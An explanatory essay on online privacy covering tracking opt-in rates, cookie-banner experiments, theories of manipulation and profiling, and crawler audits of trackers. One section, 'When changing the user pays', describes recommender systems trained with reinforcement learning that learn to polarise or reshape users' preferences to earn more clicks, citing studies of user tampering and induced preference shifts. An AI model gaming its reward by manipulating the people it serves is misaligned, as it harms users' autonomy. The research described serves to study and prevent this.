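Since April 2021, Apple has required other companies' apps to ask permission before tracking users across apps and websites. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from opt-out to opt-in. Soon after the change, the analytics company Flurry found that 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide agreed to tracking (IAPP, *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*). Adjust, another analytics company, put the rate at 16% in May 2021 and, in its 2022 report, at 25% (IAPP, *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*).

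The newest figure, also from Adjust, is a worldwide opt-in rate of 38% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Adjust Report*). About 62% therefore did not opt in, which is much closer to what surveys would predict than any result in the MIT study.

Other companies report higher rates. IT Brief UK reported AppsFlyer's 2025 figures as just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany. Part of the difference may come from how companies count users who block apps from asking at all. Leaving them out gives a higher rate than counting them as refusals. Adjust and AppsFlyer also serve app advertisers, who would like the rates to be high.

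The wording Apple requires in other companies' prompts probably increases refusals. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the US and UK either that prompt or the gentler one Apple uses for its own personalised advertising. The prompt for other companies lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. If gentler wording raised Adjust's 38% agreement rate by the same amount, about half of users would still refuse.

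In experiments, people usually accept all cookies even when the banner's design is neutral. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed them cookie banners in randomly varied designs and, where possible, carried out their choices on the site. When the banner showed the options to accept, reject or adjust settings side by side, they accepted all cookies 65% of the time on sites the researchers assigned and 61% of the time in their own browsing. A British experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team also found that most people accept everything on a neutral banner.

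People willing to install an extension that records their browsing are probably less worried than average. The requests also differ, because Apple's prompt is only about tracking, whereas "accept all" covers both cookies that make a site work and those that serve advertising. Among the few people in the American study who chose by category, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions, and 7% allowed them for choosing and delivering advertisements.

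The placement of the buttons strongly affected people's choices. Moving the "reject" button to a settings page cut rejections by 18 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9 points in ordinary browsing. Moving "accept" there instead cut acceptance by 46 and 43 points. The extra step took about four seconds. People who wanted to accept or reject tracking would presumably have taken it, so most do not seem to care enough about tracking on any single website to add four seconds to the choice.

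### What one choice can reveal

Solove argues that the privacy paradox compares two different things, the general attitudes people express in surveys and their decisions about the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient. Someone can value privacy highly and still tell a shop their postcode, because little harm is likely to follow. Solove also rejects the argument that biases and manipulation distort people's behaviour, because that argument accepts that there is a paradox to explain.

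Because of this argument, no single experiment can establish how much people value privacy in general. However, people do not give every kind of data to every kind of company whenever they have the choice. If they did, their claim to value privacy would mean very little. The refusals on Apple's phones and the Australians who would give health information to a doctor but not to a social network both show that people treat recipients differently.

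### Resignation and the Australian complaints

Communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer another explanation, which they call digital resignation. People want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it, so they comply. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example through privacy policies that are hard to understand. Users who accept tracking may therefore be resigned to it rather than indifferent.

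In the OAIC's 2026 survey, 64% of Australians had had concerns about how an organisation handled their information, but only about 12% had raised one with the organisation. The survey asked the 790 people who had not raised their concerns why, and let them choose several reasons. Of this group, 56% thought complaining would make no difference, 51% thought it was too hard or time-consuming, 40% did not know how, and 25% said the issue did not feel serious enough. These were the four most common reasons, and they correspond roughly to the rival explanations of the privacy paradox.

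Indifference therefore comes last, but people may find it easier to say that a complaint was pointless than to admit they couldn't be bothered. The 51% could also include people who were mildly annoyed but unwilling to spend ten minutes on a complaint. The question covers only problems people had noticed.

People who expected no result from complaining were probably right. Of the 173 people who did complain, 9% said the organisation had resolved the issue to their satisfaction, 24% got an explanation but no meaningful outcome, and 19% gave up.

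Resignation also fits how people treat privacy policies. In the same survey, 69% said they always or often agreed to policies without reading most or all of them. This group was as likely as everyone else to have become more concerned over five years (87%), but more likely to feel they had little or no control (82% against 69%).

Other answers suggest that resignation has limits. Only 36% agreed that personal information is no longer private and that people have to get used to this, compared with 38% in 2020, while 40% disagreed. In addition, 61% said that better design could often or almost always avoid the need to give up personal information for convenience. Many Australians seem to doubt that they can change anything themselves but believe that companies could.

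### Do people know enough to consent?

Turow's surveys test a different explanation, that people don't understand companies' practices or the law. Most of the American adults surveyed do badly on true-or-false questions about both. Someone who wrongly believes that the law forbids a company to sell their data has not meaningfully agreed to the sale by clicking "accept".

Farronato and colleagues found that about 52% of their participants believed that closing a cookie banner rejects cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. In ordinary browsing, people clicked "reject" on 14% of neutral banners and closed 22% without choosing. After allowing for what people thought closing meant, the researchers estimated that people had intended to reject cookies on 30% of the banners. About half of the intended refusals therefore ended up as something else, usually consent.

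Knowing about privacy rights and policies does not always lead people to act. In Australia, 45% of people know they can ask an organisation for the personal information it holds about them, but only 11% have ever done so. Zou found that users' knowledge of an AI company's policy on training data predicted whether they protected themselves, but their level of concern did not. That could mean that knowledge leads to action, or that people who already want to protect their data are more likely to look up the policy.

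### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation fits part of the evidence. In slides from February 2026, Farronato and colleagues sort users into 45% who strongly prefer accepting cookies, 18% who strongly prefer rejecting them and 37% who vary by site. Indifference, or liking what cookies do, could account for most of the first group, but not for the majority who refuse tracking on Apple's phones. Hidden buttons lower refusals on cookie banners by up to 18 percentage points, but about 60% of people accept even when nothing is hidden. Ignorance explains many of the cases where people close the banner, but the MIT students who received more information did not consistently choose more privacy.

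None of the experiments described above tests resignation. The reasons Australians gave in surveys are consistent with it, but the privacy paradox is a reason to doubt survey answers.

One experiment could separate four possible reasons people don't act on their privacy concerns: obstacles to refusing, ignorance, resignation and indifference. Researchers would ask people for permission to track them and randomly vary whether refusing is as easy as agreeing, whether the request explains who receives the data, and whether it offers credible proof that refusing stops the tracking. Refusals should rise with an easy button if obstacles deter people, with the explanation if people are uninformed, and with the proof if they are resigned. If people are indifferent, none of the three changes should matter much. The researchers would need to test all eight combinations, because someone who is both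 uninformed and resigned might refuse only after getting both the explanation and the proof. The effects of Apple's prompt can't show which reason applies, because it changed the default, the wording and the effort of refusing at the same time.

The evidence is weaker still for recommendation systems. Apple's rule concerns data from other companies, so an app can rank its feed by what people watch inside it without showing Apple's prompt. To test whether people act on worries about the feed itself, researchers could measure what share of users switch to the profiling-free option required by the Digital Services Act and still use it a month later. This would reveal little about identity manipulation, which people may not notice.

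### What a high concern figure can justify

When many people report concern about a practice, that is good evidence that they object to it when someone describes it to them. This is enough reason for a government to investigate the practice, make companies explain it and require that refusing be as easy as agreeing. The cookie experiment also supports this last requirement, because hidden buttons and misunderstood defaults led people to give consent they did not intend.

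The figure can't show whether most people would refuse if asked, how much they would pay to avoid tracking, or whether the practice harms them. A ban on personalisation would need evidence of harm, and choosing a default also takes more than a survey. In Australia, 93% of respondents agreed that privacy settings should be the most protective by default. But Farronato and colleagues calculated that, among designs with a banner on every site, users would be best off with one that gives clear options and treats closing the banner as acceptance.

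That calculation treats people's apparent choices as what they want and leaves out effects on others, such as the friends whose addresses the MIT students handed over. By the same calculation, letting people choose once in their browser is worth about $3.70 more per user each week than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. In the accompanying survey, 62% preferred this option. It would suit both people who accept everything and people who refuse everything, so a government could adopt it without first deciding how much the public cares about privacy.

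Low rates of protective behaviour are also a weak argument for leaving companies alone, because they come from settings in which companies choose the defaults, many users misread the buttons and few complaints succeed. Behaviour can be quite different when those conditions change, as on Apple's phones, where 62% of people do not agree to tracking.

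## Theories of covert manipulation and of profiled identity

Someone who refuses tracking on their phone still gets a feed that learns from what they do inside the app. Whether that feed manipulates them depends partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers and lawyers dispute. A regulator who thinks manipulation has to be hidden will probably accept disclosure as enough, while one who thinks it can happen in the open will also ask why a company chose a particular way of influencing people.

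One case can test the theories. Suppose that Marek, who has recently separated from his partner, scrolls through a social media app late at night. He lingers on videos about break-ups, has stopped messaging friends at weekends and taps on more advertisements after 11 pm. The app's software infers from this that he is lonely and starts showing him advertisements for a dating app at night. He knows that they are advertisements, but he doesn't know that the software has inferred he is lonely or why they appear at night.

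### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, and much of the recent debate starts from this definition. The paper contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late in summer persuades them if she points out the extra commission or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening their jobs. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account, whereas a manipulator interferes with how people make up their minds without their knowing it.

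Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference between temptation and manipulation with a martini lover who ought not to drink. Some friends openly display fine martinis in front of her. Others, who know that she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. On this account, the friends with the martinis only tempt her, because she can weigh their behaviour like any other fact, while the friends who post the articles manipulate her, even though she makes a better decision by her own standards.

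An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. For example, smokers can roughly guess who put graphic warnings on cigarette packets and why. But if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. The definition also requires intent, so an influence that escapes notice by accident does not count as manipulation.

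An attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, as with deception. It must affect how the person decides, even if they might have made the same choice anyway. Outsiders can rarely establish this, so Susser and colleagues concentrate on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. These practices are hidden, exploit weaknesses in decision-making and target particular people. Strictly, only hiddenness is necessary. Exploiting weaknesses is how the practices work, and closer targeting makes them more worrying.

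Profiling helps a manipulator by revealing a person's weaknesses, including some that the person cannot see, because a company can compare one user with millions of others. A feed can then target those weaknesses by changing what it shows each user and when, whereas a billboard shows every driver the same picture. People also tend to focus on what their phones show them and pay little attention to how the software arranges it, much as people wearing glasses rarely notice the lenses.

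Marek's case resembles one that Susser and colleagues discuss. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied offering tools to target advertisements on that basis. Susser and colleagues considered the reported practice clearly manipulative, because few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advertisement at a particular moment. They left open whether Facebook had engaged in it.

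Susser and colleagues were more lenient towards Uber, the ride-hailing company, which sent drivers who tried to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The messages exploited people's attachment to goals, but the pressure was visible and not closely targeted. They would start to worry if Uber secretly sent the messages when a driver's bills were due. Marek's advertisements do something similar with loneliness. If the company chose to reach lonely people at night without telling them, its practice is manipulative under their account.

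### Must manipulation be hidden?

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that manipulation can be completely open. *(Online) Manipulation* collects his examples. In one, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how such targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her plans.

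Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view defines manipulation by what the target notices, when it should look at what the manipulator does. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place, although the salesman did what he would have done to a less alert customer. The view might also make victims partly responsible for noticing manipulation. Governments could then conclude that they should teach users to spot it and need not restrain the companies.

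On Klenk's alternative, someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

- They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- They disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first described manipulation as careless influence. Because "careless" suggested laziness, Klenk now calls it indifferent influence in *Rethinking Manipulation*. Manipulators often plan meticulously, but they do not care whether the plan helps the other person see reasons.

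Susser and colleagues reply to examples like the guilt trip that the father either coerced his daughter, if she could not resist the pressure, or persuaded her with bad reasons, if she could. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) suggest that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts to hide the strategy, and describe attempted covertness as central to manipulation. This answers much of the objection about the salesman, because he tried to hide what he was doing and so attempted manipulation even if the buyer saw through him. Klenk considers a definition based on attempts and points out that Susser and colleagues require success, but Susser and colleagues can already condemn the attempt because they focus on practices.

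The dilemma is less convincing when the manipulator hides nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager's intention is obvious, so the example also counts against philosophers who argue that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. It would be odd to say that the parent who gives in was coerced or was persuaded by bad reasons, so ordinary usage favours Klenk here.

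The dispute is narrower for recommendation systems than these examples suggest, because users can know that advertisements are targeted without knowing which inference produced the one on the screen. Most participants in the British study of Facebook's tracking tool knew that the company collected data for advertising, but most were still surprised by what they found. Few users are in Zaire's position. The details of the influence are hidden from most users, so both views can condemn it.

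The views differ on cases where a company explains its algorithm's output. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind that output can itself be manipulative. A platform might test several explanations for its dating advertisements and keep the one that earns the most clicks. The explanation would be true, but the platform would have chosen it for its effect on users.

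Klenk's definition is broad. Much advertising and some parenting would count as manipulative, since the seller or parent often picks whatever method works. Klenk accepts this because manipulation, on this view, is not always wrong. But then calling a feed manipulative does not settle whether anyone should object to it.

### Nudging for profit

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for companies' exploitation of consumers' predictable errors, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. They argued that competition rewards this, because companies that refuse to exploit such errors may lose business to those that do. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Calo, also a legal scholar, calls the practice "nudging for profit" and argues that digital commerce lets companies find each individual's weaknesses.

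Calo describes how a company might exploit customers' irrational choices. It would model what a rational customer would choose, search millions of transactions for profitable departures from the model, and wait for the same circumstances to recur. Calo concedes that modelling rational choice is probably infeasible, because what is sensible for a young investor may be reckless for an old one. A company could instead look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour and record which ones were profitable, without needing to know why they happened. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the company could advertise jewellery after power cuts.

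In experiments, people were more willing to answer a personal question after a computer had given information about itself, such as the year it was made. A company could use tricks like this to learn which biases affect a person most, then use those biases to draw out still more information. Calo calls this "disclosure ratcheting". He was largely predicting what companies would be able to do, and noted that digital advertising in 2014 mostly matched products to people.

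Marek's advertisements fit the prediction well. Calo's warning sign is influence combined with diverging interests, and a dating app that charges by the month loses a customer whenever someone finds a lasting partner. Susser and colleagues think this misses the deeper problem, because the friends who posted articles about calories wanted what was good for the drinker and still manipulated her.

Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, concentrates on the continuous adjustment. A nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes how options are presented without forbidding any or changing their cost much. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges everyone in the same way. Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) describes nudges that software keeps revising, using each person's responses and patterns found across the population. If Marek ignores a photograph of a couple on Tuesday,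 he may see a joke about bad first dates on Wednesday. If men with similar habits respond best on Sunday nights, the software can target him then too. Each advertisement may be harmless on its own, so judging them one at a time would miss the software's continuing search for what works on him.

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google collect far more behavioural data than they need to improve their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell those predictions to business customers. She says competition then pushes companies from watching people towards modifying their behaviour, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. One of her examples is the game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses for the players it brought to their premises. On her account, the dating company is buying a more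 certain outcome, predicted from data about Marek's loneliness.

Critics say that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's claims about itself at face value. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues that companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to impress advertisers, that people get used to new tricks, and that the platforms' real power comes from monopoly. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts in an alarmed tone instead of an admiring one. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica is an example of the problem. It boasted of targeting voters' "inner demons", and Susser and colleagues treat its methods as manipulative while admitting that nobody knows how well they worked.

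Zuboff's claim about the incentive is well supported, since advertisers do pay for clicks, purchases and visits. But this does not establish that companies can produce such behaviour on demand. Marek may have been about to install a dating app anyway, in which case the platform identified a likely customer and took credit for an installation it did not cause. To measure the advertisements' effect, the platform would have to withhold them from a random half of similar users and compare how many in each half installed the app.

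The next table lists variations of Marek's case and the results of three tests for each: whether the influence is intentionally hidden, whether the influencer is indifferent to showing reasons, and whether a company profits from a customer's weakness against the customer's interests.

| Version of the case | Hidden influence | Indifference | Profit from weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose to target lonely people and does not tell them | Manipulative | Manipulative | Objectionable |
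| A label explains that the app inferred loneliness and chose the hour | Not manipulative | Manipulative if clicks decided the method | Objectionable |
| The software found the pattern and no employee knows about it | Doubtful, as nobody meant to hide it | Manipulative if nobody cared how it worked | Objectionable |
| A charity advertises a free helpline in the same way, with no label | Manipulative, though perhaps justified | Depends on why it chose this method | Not objectionable |

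A rule that required only the label would satisfy the hidden-influence test, but Marek would still see the same advertisements at the same hour. The version in which no employee knows is probably the most realistic for a large platform, and it is the hardest for a definition that requires intent to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several responses to this problem, such as dropping the intent requirement, calling the result "manipulation-like", or blaming designers who took too little care to prevent it.

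### The person in the profile

These accounts are mainly about Marek's decisions. Other theorists ask how the system profiles him, and whether that profile can change how he sees himself.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender Systems and Their Ethical Challenges*, treat autonomy and personal identity together. Recommendations can support autonomy by filtering out irrelevant options, but they can also limit it by nudging people in one direction, trying to hook them on some kinds of content or narrowing what they see. Milano and colleagues start from the idea that people understand themselves partly through the categories they belong to, and give two reasons why profiling can disturb this self-understanding.

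One reason is that the system's model of a person keeps changing as other people use the system. Marek could move into a group that gets dating advertisements without doing anything new, because thousands of others who watch woodworking videos at midnight have started clicking on those advertisements. On this view the system helps to construct an identity rather than discovering one that was already there. The other reason is that the categories may mean nothing to the people in them, so Marek might not recognise himself in his profile even if he could read it. A person might call themselves a "dog owner" but not someone who "bought a novelty sweater", though the second category may predict purchases just as well.

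The media scholar John Cheney-Lippold develops a similar idea in *We Are Data* (2017). He writes algorithmic categories in quotation marks, so that "woman" means a pattern in data that a company has labelled as female. A marketing firm may use someone's browsing to estimate the probability that they are a "woman", and revise the estimate after they visit a few more pages. The label can be wrong about the person's gender and still help the firm predict what they buy. The category also changes as the browsing habits of the people in it change.

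Cheney-Lippold's starkest example is the US National Security Agency. According to press reports in 2013, its analysts needed 51% confidence that a target was foreign before collecting their communications. Someone's legal protection could therefore depend on a statistical "citizenship" that they had never heard of and could not dispute. A dating advertisement matters less, but Marek cannot dispute the inferred "loneliness" that prompted it either.

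A profile can assign someone an identity without changing how he sees himself. Marek's could label him lonely for years while he thought of himself as contented and busy. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way people can change in response to a classification, but in many of his cases, such as psychiatric diagnoses, people knew how others classified them. Marek never sees the word "lonely", so the profile would have to change him through the content, for example by showing him so many videos about being left that he came to see the separation as the central fact about himself. He might also infer the label from his feed, like the interviewee who searched old posts to find out why Facebook thought he was depressed.

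Cheney-Lippold and Milano et al. establish that companies assign people identities they neither choose nor see. They do not establish whether these identities cause people to change.

### If all culture shapes taste

A sceptic can reply that nobody chooses their tastes from scratch, since parents, schools, churches, friends and radio stations shape people long before any feed does. Economists had a similar argument about advertising. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1961 that almost all wants beyond the most basic, including the desire for music and literature, come from other people, and that this does not make them worthless.

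Hayek's reply refutes the claim that a preference is suspect merely because someone else caused it, but it does not show that every way of causing one is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

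Susser and colleagues describe two differences between online manipulation and social pressure, such as telling girls that women make poor engineers. Online manipulators target individuals using information about each one, and it is easy to identify who benefits. Neither feature is enough to make influence wrong, since a good teacher also tailors her teaching to each pupil, and a record company obviously benefits when a radio station plays its songs.

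Philosophers have several explanations for why manipulation is sometimes wrong. One is that it harms people, but harm cannot be the only explanation if the friends who posted about calories did something questionable. Another is that it treats people as devices to operate, with no regard for whether they have good reasons to act. The most common explanation is that it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make choices for reasons one can stand behind. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so claims that online technology reduces autonomy need to be tested.

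John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, offers a more useful standard for changes in taste: roughly, a desire is someone's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it. Someone who discovers jazz through a streaming service probably won't feel alienated from it on learning that the service had noticed they liked saxophones. Marek might feel differently on learning that the app waited until he was loneliest. The standard also explains why many LGBTQ users are grateful for a feed that helped them recognise their sexuality, and why some might still resent that a company guessed it before they had told anyone.

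The standard can fail because a feed could also shape how people reflect. Someone made angry by years of angry videos may look back and think only that the feed showed them the truth. Public culture has a partial remedy because other people can see it and argue with it. Parents can complain about a billboard, and critics can mock a television advertisement. Nobody else sees Marek's feed, so nobody can tell him that it has become rather bleak.

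Secrecy, the use of a weakness and a conflict of interest thus matter more together than any of them does alone. Shaping someone becomes harder to defend when a company uses what it knows about their weak moments for its own ends, in a way that they would reject if they learned of it and that neither they nor anyone around them can notice.

### When changing the user pays

The theories above assume that someone is trying to influence the user. Computer scientists have shown how software could change what people want even if nobody intends it, and the basic reason is mathematical.

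Suppose that a user clicks on 50% of the cooking videos a feed shows and 30% of the outrage videos. Cooking stays at 50%. Each outrage video shown raises the chance of a click on the next one by two percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%. After k outrage videos, the chance of a click on the next is therefore:

chance = 0.30 + 0.02 × k, but never more than 0.80

Over 10 videos, cooking yields 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 expected clicks. The click rate for outrage starts at 30% and reaches 48% on the tenth video, an average of 39%, so outrage yields 3.9. Over 100 videos, cooking yields 50. The first 25 outrage videos average 54% and yield 13.5 clicks, and the other 75 yield 0.80 × 75 = 60, for a total of 73.5. The two plans tie at 21 videos, and outrage yields more after that.

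A system that looks only at the next click will always choose cooking for this user, because 50% is higher than 30%. If the system instead adds up clicks over a long session, it will choose outrage and accept fewer clicks at first, because this makes the user more likely to click later. This can happen even if the designers never thought about outrage, since they asked the system only to maximise clicks over time, and changing the user turned out to be the best way to do that.

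Engineers usually express this kind of patience as a discount factor, a number below 1 by which the system multiplies the value of a click once for each video it must wait. In the example, if the session has no fixed end, outrage becomes the better plan when the discount factor reaches about 0.92, so a seemingly technical setting would determine whether the system changed the user.

A system that optimizes only for the next click is not entirely safe either. If friends sent this user 11 outrage videos during a political crisis, the chance of a click on the next one would be 52%. The system would then switch to outrage videos and push that chance up to 80%.

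Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how far-sighted behaviour can emerge by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs, here its users, that the system itself causes. They built a simple test in which a program could gain a little now by reducing its later rewards, and trained it to maximise only immediate reward. When they added an outer process that repeatedly kept and copied the best-performing versions, the programs could learn to give up immediate reward for later gains. One remedy was to keep moving programs between groups of simulated users, so that no program benefited from the changes it had caused.

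In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a feed of political content run by a program trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards software for the results of its choices, often over long sequences. The program consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because polarised users then clicked more reliably on content that matched their new views. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argued that the usual safeguards against programs tampering with their own reward do not prevent this, since the program earns real clicks from users it has changed.

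Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that choosing a recommendation system in effect means choosing how it will affect its users. They propose using a model trained on past records to estimate, before release, how a new system would change people's tastes. Designers can then compare this with how tastes would have changed without the system's influence, and penalise the system for the difference. In simulations, penalised systems avoided manipulative shifts and still kept users engaged.

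The cooking example shows how such a penalty could work. Outrage gains 23.5 more clicks than cooking over 100 videos by moving the user 50 points. If the user's taste for outrage would otherwise have stayed the same, a penalty of more than 0.47 clicks per point would make cooking the better plan. That baseline is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how a heavy user's tastes would have developed without a feed. A life without a feed still includes friends, television and advertising, so choosing a baseline raises the sceptic's question about culture again.

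### What the models assume, and what platforms do

The models show what a system would do if people changed in ways the researchers chose, and the two-point rise is also invented. Real users might tire of outrage, or find it upsetting and leave. If each outrage video gave the user a 1% chance of quitting for good, and cooking videos gave none, outrage would earn only about 45 clicks over 100 videos, and cooking would again earn more. A company that counted lost users would then have a commercial reason to avoid changing people's tastes.

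The models also treat clicks as preferences. Someone who clicks on 80% of outrage videos may wish that they didn't, like the TikTok users who disliked seeing their snack habits reflected back at them. Their behaviour would have changed, but not what they wanted on reflection. Finally, a system can exploit a change only if it can learn about it, which requires long records of the same people and enough variety in what it shows them. In the example, a cautious system that never showed outrage videos would not discover that they lead to more clicks later.

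Some deployed systems optimise for user activity beyond the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, described a reinforcement-learning system running on YouTube that credited each recommendation with activity over the following four to ten hours. The *New York Times* reported that year that Chen had told an industry conference the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but said the aim was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos.

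A system that plans over several hours could exploit a change as fast as the one in the example, where 21 short videos might take 15 minutes, but it would gain little from a change that took months. Leading users to new videos can also mean broadening their tastes, and no public evidence shows that YouTube's system or any other learned to alter preferences because altered users were more profitable. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders cannot inspect most companies' training goals or long-term records.

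X's published formula has no term for how a post might change the user, so it does not plan ahead in this way. But companies commonly compare versions of a feed by giving them to different groups of users for some weeks and keeping the version that performs best. This resembles the outer process in Krueger and colleagues' test. If one version performs best because it has slowly made its users easier to engage, the company will adopt it, and its engineers may believe they have only improved the predictions.

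## Measurements of tracking and data leakage

Outsiders can record the data that a browser or phone sends, even though they cannot inspect most companies' ranking software. They can also test whether refusing tracking changes what is sent, and ask users to share the data that companies let them download.

### What crawlers find on websites

A crawler is software that opens websites automatically and logs every request they make. For *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026) ran one on machines in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It visited the same 10,000 globally popular sites in each country, opening up to three pages on each and repeating every visit three times. It accepted cookie banners where it could and compared the requests with public lists of known trackers.

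Depending on the country, between 68% and 71% of these sites loaded at least one third-party tracker. The average number of different trackers per site ranged from 6.9 in India to 11.4 in the UAE. Between 10% and 17% fingerprinted the browser. Among sites popular mainly within one country, the share with a third-party tracker varied much more, from 35% in Algeria to 65% in the UAE.

The visitor's country affected which trackers a site loaded more than whether it loaded any. For any two countries, at most half of the global sites loaded exactly the same trackers. On 330 sites, a script from Yandex, a Russian technology company, fingerprinted visitors from Algeria or the UAE but not from Germany, India or the United States. The script runs one kind of fingerprinting only if an internal setting called "isEU" is zero, which explains why it did not fingerprint visitors from Germany. The rest of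 the code was too scrambled for the researchers to tell why it also excluded India and the United States.

A few companies account for much of the tracking. In a crawl of the 10,000 most popular sites, *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) counted 5,938 third parties present on at least two sites, but only 719 present on more than 1% of the sites. The eight most common all belonged to Google. Some third parties only deliver code or images, so a third party's presence does not prove tracking.

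These figures probably undercount trackers, because the lists are incomplete and some sites behave differently when they detect a crawler. They also apply to people who accept cookies, so someone who refuses would meet fewer trackers. In a 2019 Pew survey, 72% of Americans said that companies track all, almost all or most of what they do online. "Most" is quite accurate for popular websites, but "all" overstates tracking by third parties, since about three in ten of these sites loaded no tracker on the lists.

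### Does refusing stop the tracking?

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) reports a May 2026 crawl that tried to visit 3,000 sites from the UK and reached 2,061. The crawler loaded each site afresh three times, once to ignore the cookie notice, once to accept it and once to reject it, and waited a minute each time for late requests. The table shows the number of requests per site to known trackers.

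| Situation | Sites | Mean requests | Median requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site has no cookie notice | 1,003 | 35.9 | 7 |
| Notice shown, nothing clicked | 1,058 | 43.4 | 16 |
| Notice accepted | 899 | 218.5 | 51 |
| Notice rejected | 602 | 44.5 | 18 |

Of the 590 sites where the crawler managed both to accept and to reject, 451 sent fewer tracker requests after a rejection than after an acceptance, and 38 sent more. But rejecting did not reduce tracking below its level before any click, and 62% of the sites sent slightly or considerably more requests after a rejection than before it. Clicking "reject" avoids most of the extra tracking that follows accepting, but not the tracking that starts as the page loads.

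Not all of those requests broke the law. The sites came from a worldwide list, so UK rules may not cover some of them, and since February 2026 the UK has exempted certain analytics cookies from consent. A 2023 study by Bouhoula and colleagues, which Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite, came closer to testing whether sites honour a refusal. The researchers examined 97,000 websites in the EU and found that 65% of those with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after the user refused.

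People also need a button that lets them reject cookies. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. Among the 2,479 that showed a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% in September 2024. The software missed many banners and some buttons, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The share also varied by country, from 14% in Lithuania and Bulgaria to 61% in Denmark.

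Accepting tracking cookies on one site can undo a refusal on another. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) used a crawler to accept cookie banners on some of the 20,000 most popular sites. When the crawler then visited other sites, its browser sent the resulting tracking cookies even before the crawler had answered those sites' banners. The trackers recognised the browser by these cookies. Someone who accepts once, perhaps because a site hides its reject button, may therefore weaken later refusals.

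Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that tells each site a user visits not to sell or share their data. California requires businesses to obey it, unlike the older Do Not Track signal, which never had legal force. In March 2026 the firm webXray tested 7,587 websites popular in California with the setting on and off, as described in MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of those sites set advertising cookies even after the user had opted out. EMARKETER's *Big Tech platforms continue tracking users who opt out, audit finds* gives failure rates of 86% for Google's advertising services, 69% for Meta's and 50% for Microsoft's.

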